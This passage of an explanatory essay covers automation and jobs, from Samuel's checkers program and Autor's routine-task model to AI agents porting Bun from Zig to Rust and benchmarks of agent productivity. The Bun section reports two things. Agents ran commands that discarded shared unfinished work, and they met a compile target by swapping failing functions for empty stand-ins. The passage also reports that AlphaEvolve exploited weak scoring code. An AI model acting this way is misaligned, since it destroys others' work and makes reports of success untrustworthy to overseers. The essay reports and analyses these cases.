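Checkers is a poor example of the danger, however. The program usually took about 30 seconds per move and then waited for its opponent. Samuel could interrupt it, restore earlier weights, or turn off the learning while he tested its play against games by masters. At worst, a bad move lost the game. The program shows that people may not understand a machine's choices as it makes them, but Wiener needed other examples to show that this could be disastrous.

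Wiener's bottle factory example does not require the machine to learn. A fixed program that made bottles as fast as possible would also bankrupt the owner. His argument about time therefore applies to older automation too, wherever machines act quickly and mistakes are hard to reverse. Learning limits how much people can find out beforehand. Engineers can spend months reading a fixed program before anyone switches it on, but reading a learning procedure does not reveal the behaviour that experience will produce. People can regain some of that time by freezing the weights and testing the system before use, as Samuel did. They lose it again if the system keeps learning in use or meets situations that the tests did not cover.

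Others in the 1960s also worried about speed. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) discussed a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that military computers might react before the people nominally in charge had time to judge. Burck thought the warning one-sided because it assumed that people would take the worst possible course, but he conceded that it made a valid point. He wrote that military and computer experts were already studying the problem. This is a better reply to Wiener than the one about intentions. It allows for machines outpacing people but depends on people restricting what they let such machines do. Whether people will restrict them enough depends on institutions and incentives, so the design of a checkers program cannot settle the question.

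### Machines that program machines

Samuel also told Burck that he expected future programs to modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them. Programs would also instruct one machine to program another, or to design and build a more powerful one. None of this worried him, because a machine could do these things only after somebody had shown it how. He argued that instructing a machine in "the art of being intelligent" takes more understanding than duplicating that intelligence. People would therefore have to keep increasing their own understanding, and he thought this would keep them ahead of the machines.

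Samuel also predicted that human understanding would keep ahead of what machines can do, which goes further than his claim about what people put into them. His own program is weak evidence for this prediction, because he could make it improve at checkers without understanding the game better than the finished program did. Knowing how a learning procedure works is not enough to predict what a particular set of weights will do in a particular position.

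Samuel allowed one apparent exception, that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells are connected. Burck described early attempts in this direction, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters by strengthening some of its connections. In his 1959 paper, Samuel expected this approach to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but he chose a more specialised design because practical devices of that kind seemed a long way off.

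Today's language models are artificial neural networks, so they descend from the approach that Samuel set aside. They are not copies of the brain, and his exception does not strictly cover them. But his confidence rested partly on the idea that people would have to understand thinking before they could build general-purpose machines that imitated it. Developers have instead trained very capable networks whose inner workings they only partly understand. That makes his reassurance about machines that program other machines harder to rely on than it was in 1964.

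### Blaming the machine

Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost twenty years later, commenting on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and accused those who shared it of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had attributed the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

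Wiener's 1960 paper is closer to that earlier view than Samuel acknowledged. The factory owner who asks for as many bottles as possible and the general who trains a machine on the wrong war game both show human failings, and Samuel thought it unfair to blame the machine for them. But Wiener worried that a fast machine could turn an ordinary human mistake into a disaster before anyone noticed, regardless of who was to blame.

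In 1981 Samuel also commented on employment, though the checkers program offers no evidence on that subject because it did not do anyone's job. Wiener had expected the automatic factory to arrive sooner than it did and had underestimated how useful computers would be for handling information. Samuel thought that by 1981 computers would have been displacing many more white-collar workers than factory workers if a growing economy had not created an "insatiable demand for data processing".

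## Office computers and the limits of explicit rules

The white-collar jobs that Samuel had in mind in 1981 were already changing. Businesses were using computers for much of the calculating and record-keeping that bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do. Economists later found that the industries and firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates, but they could not say why computers made graduates more useful. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain this by looking at how computers work.

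### Tasks that people can write as rules

Like Lovelace, Autor and colleagues began with the Jacquard loom. They called it arguably the first digital computer, because its stored instructions specified in advance what it would do in every situation. One surviving program, which wove a portrait of Jacquard, used more than 10,000 cards. Although the real price of computing power had fallen more than a trillion-fold by 2003, people still had to write the instructions.

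Autor and colleagues called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people did not understand the rules well enough to write them in code. Driving through traffic was nonroutine in this sense, even for a commuter who took the same road every morning, because nobody could write down how to do it. They also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gave them four categories.

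| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |

Computers that ran assembly machinery continued a trend as old as the Industrial Revolution. In record-keeping, however, computers could do the work of clerks, whereas nineteenth-century office technology had created many clerical jobs. Autor and colleagues called this a "qualitative enlargement in the set of tasks that machines can perform". If they were right, automation had already broken with one earlier pattern while computers still followed only instructions specified in advance.

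They put their assumptions into a simple model of the economy:

`Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β`

Q is total output, R is routine work by people, C is routine work by computers and N is nonroutine work. β, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how much nonroutine work matters. The formula adds R and C, so employers can swap one for the other and won't pay a person more for routine work than a computer would cost. It then multiplies the result by N, so extra routine work makes nonroutine work more valuable.

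Suppose that β is one half and the price of computers halves. Pay for each unit of routine work also halves, while pay for each unit of nonroutine work doubles. Employers use four times as much routine work for each unit of nonroutine work, but computers do all the additional routine work, and some people move from routine work to better-paid nonroutine work. The value of β is only for illustration, but any value between 0 and 1 would move pay in the same directions.

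In this model, Autor and colleagues assumed that each worker supplies a fixed amount of labour, so cheaper computers can change what people do and earn but not how many have jobs.

### How the content of jobs changed

An ideal test would compare two otherwise identical economies, only one of which had cheap computers. Autor and colleagues instead used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Examiners from the US Department of Labor had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics for it. Autor and colleagues chose five of these characteristics to represent the kinds of task in the grid, including two for nonroutine cognitive work, and combined the ratings with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They set the 1960 average for each kind of task at 50. A later score of 60 means that the average job ranked at the 60th percentile of the 1960 distribution.

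| Kind of task | 1970 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic, such as quantitative reasoning | 51.9 | 58.7 | +6.8 |
| Nonroutine interactive, such as managing and planning | 50.7 | 62.2 | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | 53.1 | 44.4 | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | 53.5 | 49.2 | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | 46.2 | 41.3 | −4.9 |

The timing supports their explanation. Both kinds of routine work had increased during the 1960s, before most businesses had computers. The later declines happened mainly within industries, not because some industries grew while others shrank. The industries that adopted computers fastest also moved furthest away from routine tasks, though they had not differed significantly from the rest in the 1960s.

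Some of the change took place within jobs that kept their names. In 1976, a government careers handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000, it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues estimated that changes in tasks could explain about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and that almost half of this came from changes within occupations. They described the calculation as mainly illustrative because it treats the arrival of computers as a cause, when firms make decisions about computers and the organisation of work together.

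The measures were also rough. The one for routine manual work was finger dexterity, which a surgeon needs as much as an assembly worker. When Autor and colleagues tried broader measures, most of the results were in the same direction, but the link between computers and the decline of routine cognitive work was statistically significant only for the 1990s. An industry's share of routine work in 1960 helped predict how many of its workers would use computers in 1997, but it accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The evidence shows that work moved away from routine tasks as computers spread, but it is weaker on how much of that shift the computers caused.

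### Knowing more than we can tell

Autor and colleagues took their account of nonroutine work from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of Polanyi's examples was driving, a skill that nobody can acquire just by studying the theory of the motor car. Economists use the term tacit knowledge for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words or rules. A child learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error, without knowing the physics, and most adults can recognise a friend in a baby photograph but cannot explain how.

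In 2014 David Autor named the economic problem Polanyi's paradox. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, quotes his explanation that a programmer must "first fully understand the sequence of steps" in a task and then write a program that makes the machine simulate them. If people cannot describe the steps, the programmer cannot write the program. Samuel had run into this difficulty when he tried to define the concepts that checkers experts used.

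Plenty of poorly paid work depends on tacit knowledge too. An office cleaner has to tell rubbish from papers that somebody still needs, and nobody in 2003 could have written a reliable rule for that. Many clerical and assembly jobs, which had paid middling wages, consisted largely of steps that people could write down. Computers should therefore have reduced the number of jobs in the middle of the pay scale, but not at the top or bottom. Economists call this pattern job polarisation.

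Autor found polarisation in American data for the 1980s and 1990s. In *David Autor Discovers the Rebirth of Middle Skill Jobs* (2014), the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, pointed out that he had since conceded the pattern stopped after 2000. Most of the new jobs since then had been at the bottom. If polarisation stopped while computers kept getting cheaper, the grid cannot fully explain which jobs grow.

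Pay followed a different pattern from the number of jobs. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, Autor (2022) reported how real weekly earnings changed between 1979 and 2017 for American men who worked full-time, year-round.

| Education | Change in real earnings |
|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | +43% |
| Four-year degree only | +12% |
| Some college | −10% |
| High school diploma | −21% |
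| No high school diploma | −25% |

Women's earnings rose at every level of education, though only slightly for the least educated.

In an older theory, published in 1974, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a race between education and technology. Technology raises demand for educated workers, and their pay rises faster than other people's unless schools and universities keep up. In the usual version, technology makes everyone at least a little more productive, so the theory can explain a widening pay gap but not a fall in real pay. A surplus of less educated workers cannot explain the fall either, because the share of all hours worked by people with no more than a high school education fell from over 75 percent in 1963 to under 40 percent in 2017. The grid can better explain the fall, since it allows for machines taking over the work that people were paid to do. But Autor acknowledged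 that weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and globalisation may also have contributed. The economist Lisa Lynch had also offered other explanations for stagnant wages in her published comments on his 2014 paper.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson show in *Beyond Job Displacement* that accounting clerks and inventory clerks fared differently, even though the grid puts them in the same cell. Forty years ago, accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, while inventory clerks kept stock records and worked out prices. Both followed explicit procedures, so the grid implies that both should have lost out to computers in much the same way.

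| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers took over | Filing and basic arithmetic | Tracking stock and calculating prices |
| What remained | Difficult reconciliations and other problems | Mostly counting and stocking shelves |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |
| Change in number of jobs | −32% | +175% |

Autor and Thompson's explanation is that computers removed the easier part of accounting clerks' work and the harder part of inventory clerks' work. Accounting clerks now spend more time on work that takes training, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more. Inventory clerks used to need training in tracking and pricing. Once scanners and software took over those tasks, many more people could do the job, and the competition held down wages.

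Economists had usually thought that automation reduced employers' demand for workers, which would lower both pay and employment. Autor and Thompson add that automation also changes the supply of people who can do the remaining work. When supply changes, pay and employment move in opposite directions, as they did for both groups of clerks.

A change in supply is unlikely to explain all of the growth in inventory jobs, though, since a 13 percent drop in wages would hardly lead employers to almost triple their staff. Online retailers such as Amazon were building huge warehouses, so demand for the work must have grown as well. Going by the changes in employment and wages, total pay for inventory clerks rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, while total pay for accounting clerks fell by about 5 percent.

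Two occupations picked for their contrast cannot establish a general rule, but Autor and Thompson also studied 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of job descriptions, so that the measure did not depend on anyone's opinion of a job. Tasks counted as expert if describing them took rare, specialised words, and as inexpert if they were described in common words. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations differ, its pay rose by about 18 percent. *Expertise* (2025) found that automation raised wages and reduced employment where it removed inexpert tasks, and lowered wages and increased employment where it removed expert ones.

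Whether a task counts as expert work depends on the job. Proofreading is one of a professor's simpler tasks but part of an editorial assistant's core skill, so proofreading software could help the professor and hurt the assistant. Automation's effect on a job can also reverse over time. Amazon now plans to use robots for much of its warehouse work, and if they take over the lifting and stocking, the remaining jobs may become fewer, more technical and better paid.

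Both groups of clerks used programs whose rules people had written, rather than software that makes its own plans, and the results were already too varied to predict from a simple count of automated tasks.

### Learning without written rules

In 2003, Autor and colleagues called the need for explicit instructions a binding constraint only "at present". They knew about neural networks, but these had played little part in the spread of office computers. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, argued that machine learning had made it possible to get round the constraint. Nobody has to describe how to recognise a face if a system can learn the connection between pictures and names from examples.

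In their account, a task no longer needs written rules, but its inputs and results must be measurable well enough for a machine to learn how one leads to the other. It is easy to collect thousands of credit applications with records of who repaid, but much harder to collect thousands of corporate strategies with a fair measure of how good each one was. As with Samuel's checkers program, somebody still has to know what counts as a good result, even though nobody has to know the steps in advance.

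Brynjolfsson and colleagues then asked which jobs were suitable for machine learning. Online workers used 23 statements to rate 2,069 work activities on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for 964 occupations. These scores fell in a narrow range, from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges and mechanical drafters. Scores varied much more between the tasks within a job, and few if any jobs consisted entirely of suitable tasks. An occupation's score was almost unrelated to its pay (a correlation of −0.14), so the researchers expected machine learning to affect different people than earlier computers had.

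These ratings covered only what was technically feasible with the machine learning of 2018, not cost, law or whether anyone would want to use it. They are out of date as a guide to what software can do, since language models can now write programs and hold conversations. The finding that jobs mix very different tasks should hold up better, because it depends less on the state of the technology.

Autor and Thompson note that a learned system can pick up tacit knowledge that nobody could program, but in almost all cases it cannot pass that knowledge on to people in explicit form. Autor calls this reversal of Polanyi's problem "Polanyi's revenge".

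### Why machines need not copy people

Daniel Susskind thinks economists were wrong to treat tacit knowledge as the limit of automation. He calls their rule the ALM hypothesis, after the initials of Autor, Levy and Murnane, and lists predictions that soon failed. The three gave driving as an example of work that computers could not readily do, and an early type of driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 Autor and another economist, David Dorn, said the same of taking orders in restaurants. Later that year two American chains announced they were installing 100,000 tablets so that customers could order and pay without a waiter. In 2015 the same was said of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app that did this came out within months.

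Autor explained such cases by saying that learned systems infer the rules that people follow without knowing it. Susskind argues that this still assumes too much, because a machine need not follow a person's rules at all. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it evaluated 200 million moves a second, which no human player does. A system based on 129,450 past cases can judge whether a patch of skin is cancerous about as accurately as dermatologists can, and nobody had to find out how dermatologists think. Whether people can explain how they do a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

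Deep Blue is a particularly good example for Susskind because it did not need to learn. People had written its search procedure, yet it could beat a champion whose intuition nobody could put into rules. Pre-specified instructions were therefore never as limited as the economists' rule implied, and some of the tasks that computers have taken over since 2003 are no evidence about learned systems. The restaurant tablets are the clearest example, since they run on ordinary written rules and work because the customer does part of what the waiter used to do. Autor and colleagues had made a similar point in a footnote, observing that cash machines had replaced much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation.

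Susskind proposes replacing "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if somebody can devise a routine that lets a machine do it, whether or not the routine resembles what a person does. This definition avoids the mistake about human reasoning, but it is much less useful for making predictions. An economist applying the old rule could ask workers whether they could explain their jobs, but often the only way to find out whether a task is routinisable is to try to build a suitable routine. Susskind accepts that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time, and he expects it to become far larger.

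### What follows for jobs

If people no longer have to write the rules, more tasks can be automated, including some that economists had expected to employ people displaced by computers. Autor and colleagues gave "responding to discrepancies" as an example of work that computers would make more valuable, and that is roughly what happened for accounting clerks. But an agent that finds an email about a price rise and uses it to resolve a mismatched invoice is responding to a discrepancy. If agents can do this reliably, they will take over the expert part of the job, and the next change in accounting clerks' pay could look more like what happened to inventory clerks.

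Economists were optimistic about automation because they believed that machines would always leave people a large set of tasks and make those tasks more valuable. Susskind is more pessimistic, concluding that if the set is much smaller than they thought, workers have less protection from automation. The 2003 model can illustrate his worry. In that model, pay for nonroutine work rises only because computers cannot do it. If they could, employers would pay people no more for it than the computers cost, just as they already do for routine work.

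But the model doesn't show that employment must fall, since it assumes that everyone works. In practice, computers took over the most skilled part of inventory clerks' work, and the number of those jobs more than doubled. Autor and Thompson expect something similar in health care if AI systems learn to diagnose complex conditions. Specialists might earn less, while nurse practitioners could take on work that only doctors do now, provided that the medical profession lets them.

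New kinds of work also appear. About 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to figures that Autor and Thompson cite. They do not find this entirely reassuring, because new work usually goes to different people from those who lost the old. Few displaced factory workers became computer programmers, and new work may not arrive quickly enough this time.

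The older rule had faults, but it gave economists a way to guess which jobs were at risk. Autor describes economists' thinking about technology and inequality as passing through three stages, each less optimistic than the last, to reach an "era of Artificial Intelligence uncertainty". He declined to predict that things would get worse, partly because he thinks the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. He and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

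## AI agents that write software

Programmers started using AI agents for large jobs sooner than most other workers, and their tools record every change, so there is more evidence about agents in programming than in fields such as accounting.

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, a toolkit he created for running JavaScript and TypeScript programs, in another programming language while keeping what it does. Most of Bun was written in Zig, and the agents rewrote those 535,496 lines in Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. Sumner (2026) described the job in detail in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. He has an interest in how it looks because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5.

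Sumner wanted to get rid of bugs caused by mistakes in managing memory. In Zig, programmers have to write the code that releases memory when a program has finished with it. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory, and if they release it too early or twice, the program can crash. Rust's compiler rejects many programs with these mistakes and adds most of the clean-up code itself. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand, with no time for other improvements. He says the team would never have done that, so the agents did not take this job from anyone.

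### What Sumner specified and what the agents decided

Sumner made the main decisions. He chose to port everything at once, keep Bun's architecture, and make the Rust code look like a direct translation of the Zig. The new version also had to pass Bun's existing tests. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, and Sumner read the results. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

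The port used about 50 of what Anthropic calls dynamic workflows. Typically, one copy of Claude made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies ran at once. The order of writing, reviewing and correcting was fixed, as in a workflow, but the copies chose their own edits, and Claude also wrote and revised some of the loops at Sumner's request.

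The agents decided how to write each function in Rust and where to move code when two parts of the program depended on each other. Untangling those parts revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, and the agents worked out how to fix them and then the failing tests. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output. When he saw a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the process instead of correcting the code by hand.

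Sumner needed to do this early on. About two minutes into the full run, several copies began using commands that set aside or discarded unfinished work in shared folders, so he banned those commands. Later, he asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and they met the objective without doing the work by replacing some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

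### Checking a million lines

The port added about a million lines of code. Sumner read a lot of it next to the original, but he relied mainly on the compiler, the reviewing copies and the tests.

The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught an error in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code asked a library to close a communication channel, then immediately freed the channel's memory. The library would still have been closing the channel, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed it a second time.

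Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reported that he had not skipped or deleted any tests. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* objected that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass.

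Both accounts could be true, and changing a test is not always cheating. One test gave Bun 25,000 tables nested inside one another and checked for an error message. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the tables without an error and failed the test. Somebody had to decide whether the error was part of what Bun should do or just a limit of the old version.

The port also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list and checked the result. The agents put this step inside a similar-looking Rust check, `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes, along with its contents, from the version that users receive. The step therefore ran only for developers. Two reviewers had looked at every line and presumably missed the error.

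Another bug came from a placeholder. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the agents set the block size to 64, with a note to replace it later. That value stayed in the merged code and cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, a limit some real projects exceeded.

Sumner also reported that Bun's memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB in a test that built the same project 2,000 times, and that most of the programs he timed ran 2 to 5 percent faster. Using the models cost about $165,000 at list prices. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy.

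### What people can verify

A theory from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, helps explain why this job suited agents. O'Reilly quotes him as saying that ordinary software "easily automates what you can specify", while learned systems easily automate "what you can verify". By specifying, Karpathy means writing out the steps a program must follow, not stating the result it must achieve.

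Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that to practise a task, a neural network must be able to start again after a failed attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. He was describing training, but the same conditions help an agent already in use. Bun's agents could undo a change, try another and run the tests again without waiting for a person.

They also had the old program, which together with its tests served as the specification. A request for a function that reads octal numbers doesn't specify how to handle "−7", but anyone porting an existing function can run it and see what it does. Most new software has no earlier version to consult.

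Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, from 2023, had an even more favourable task. It built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time and was scored on whether they sorted correctly and how fast they ran. Three different numbers can be arranged in only six orders, so a test can cover them all. DeepMind reported that the new routines were up to 70 percent faster on very short lists and about 1.7 percent faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. A widely used C++ library adopted them.

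AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to a program. Code written by people scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. Anyone can confirm the result with algebra. Later that year, the mathematician Terence Tao and others tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. It also sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring code, such as too much allowance for rounding errors.

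People still chose the problems and wrote the scoring code. O'Reilly warns that verification might be harder than training language models. The port supports that warning, since well over a million checks per run missed a placeholder that users ran into. A FORTRAN compiler had to preserve the meaning of any program it accepted, but Bun's agents only had to produce code that passed the available checks.

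### How much code AI writes

Companies often describe their use of AI by the share of code it writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 he put the figure at well over 30 percent. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The companies reported these figures themselves, and both sell AI coding tools.

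*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) made an independent estimate for public code, using a neural network to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,097 developers. It attributed 29 percent of Python functions written in the United States to AI, but estimated that AI had raised developers' output by only 3.6 percent. Both figures can be right if AI mostly writes code that people would otherwise have written themselves.

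### Two studies of output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a one-year target for each engineer to double the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

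The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase by a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. Counting only merged pull requests gave similar results.

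The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14 to 42 percent, depending on the method. The effect was much larger in newer parts of the company's code. In projects from before 2022, it was about 12 percent and not statistically significant. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

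In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

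| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases themselves. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. New apps had generally become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen.

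Some of the growth in commits may reflect developers who were becoming more active anyway. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, commits were still about 23 percent higher months later. This increase is much smaller than the one for AI agents, but not negligible. The study also omits software that companies build for their own use.

Both studies found that gains grew over time. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose as developers used the tools more, though the researchers could not separate the effect of experience from that of improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues think the models matter more, because the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model. If they are right, firms could benefit from the next model without much extra staff training.

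Earlier evidence was less favourable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) thinks developers now probably benefit more from AI, but it considers its newer experiment unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal suggests that they value the tools, but it does not show how much time the tools save.

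### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a release takes ten days, with four for writing code and six for design, review, testing and publishing. If writing becomes five times faster, it takes 0.8 days and the whole release takes 6.8, so the team works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the release would still take six days, and the team would be only about 1.7 times as fast. If writing were five times faster but the extra code added a day of review, the team would be about 1.3 times as fast.

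This example assumes that developers can use the time they save to start the next release. Demirer and colleagues use a stricter model, in which people put the same effort as before into each later stage. Using their estimate of how poorly extra code substitutes for that effort, the gain at the next stage is:

`gain = (θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)`

A is the factor by which the previous stage's output grows, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the next stage depends on that output. If θ is 0.4, five times as much code raises the next stage's output by about 18 percent, and unlimited code raises it by about 19 percent. The researchers acknowledge that developers would in practice shift some effort to the later stages.

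He and colleagues saw such a bottleneck develop. Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Bun's port was also much quicker to write than to release. Bun (2026) announced the finished version on 20 August, 98 days after Sumner merged the code. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists several release dates that the project announced and then missed. The port was not the only reason for the wait, since the same release included many new features and fixes for more than 2,900 issues.

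### Whether earlier tools did the same

Much of this resembles the history of FORTRAN, which reduced the work of coding but left people with the part Brooks considered hard. On this evidence, coding agents have so far greatly reduced the work in the easier part of the job and moderately reduced the work overall. The evidence also suggests that people's work is likely to move toward later stages, such as releasing and maintaining products. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises companies to use smaller teams and put more resources into those stages.

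But agents can also take over some of those later stages. FORTRAN did not review programs, whereas copies of Claude reviewed every line of the Bun port, and automated reviewers now examine most changes at the company He and colleagues studied. If those reviewers are good enough, the six days in the example could also shrink, and the gain could exceed 1.7.

It is still unclear whether they are good enough. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That finding is less informative about security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. Copies of the same model may also miss the same problems, and using more of them as reviewers would not fix that.

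### Deciding what to build

In August 2026 Sumner wrote that most of Bun's pull requests now came from "Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier they had come from people prompting Claude. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in a month from an automated account called robobun and 790 from Sumner. These figures show that agents now start many tasks as well as carrying them out. For example, software that looks for crashes in Bun sends any it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review.

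In that example, people had already decided that Bun should not crash. Agents would be deciding what to build if they proposed features that nobody had requested, chose among them and put them into a product. A researcher could check whether this was happening by tracing a sample of new features back to the person or agent that first suggested them.

The number of proposals that people reject would also matter. A team that reads a hundred suggestions and accepts ten is still making the decisions, but a team that accepts 98 without comment has largely handed them over, even if a person approves each one. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, but those approvals were of particular pieces of code and may be weak evidence of who chose the product's features.

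Knowing who writes the tests would also help. Bun's developers had recorded what they wanted in its tests before any agent began the port. If agents choose a feature and write both its code and its tests, passing those tests shows only that the agents' work is consistent. People would need another way to find out whether the feature is what they want, such as checking whether anyone uses it.

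## AI agents on freelance projects and the dispute over jobs

Bun's agents could run more than a million checks on their code without human judgment. Most work done on a computer has no such tests, so a person has to judge whether a floor plan or a product video is good enough. In October 2025 the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents do such work well enough for a paying client. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects.

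Despite this low score, Mazeika and colleagues argued that AI "differs qualitatively from other automation technologies", because its developers are trying to automate human intelligence itself. They compared it with the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people who did arithmetic for a living. Those people retrained for jobs the calculator could not do, but a machine with general cognitive skills might be able to do the new jobs too.

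According to this argument, the effect on jobs depends on how many kinds of work one machine can do and how soon it can do the work that people turn to next, not on whether a person or the software writes the steps. Samuel's program generated its own plans, but it could only play checkers.

### How the index works

The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of a past job. They also found some projects elsewhere online. After checking and cleaning the projects, they kept 240, each with a written brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work.

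The price of a project is what the freelancer earned for it or, if that figure is unavailable, the freelancer's estimate of a fair price. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. The averages are much higher, at $632.60 and 28.9 hours, because of a few very large jobs.

The choice of projects affects the results in both directions. The researchers left out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting months for results, which is probably hard for agents. But they also left out several kinds of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those jobs. The index therefore cannot measure the share of all remote work that agents could do.

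Three people compare each result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, perhaps because most of the failures were obvious. Over a third of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and about a sixth contained corrupted files.

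### An advertisement and an animation

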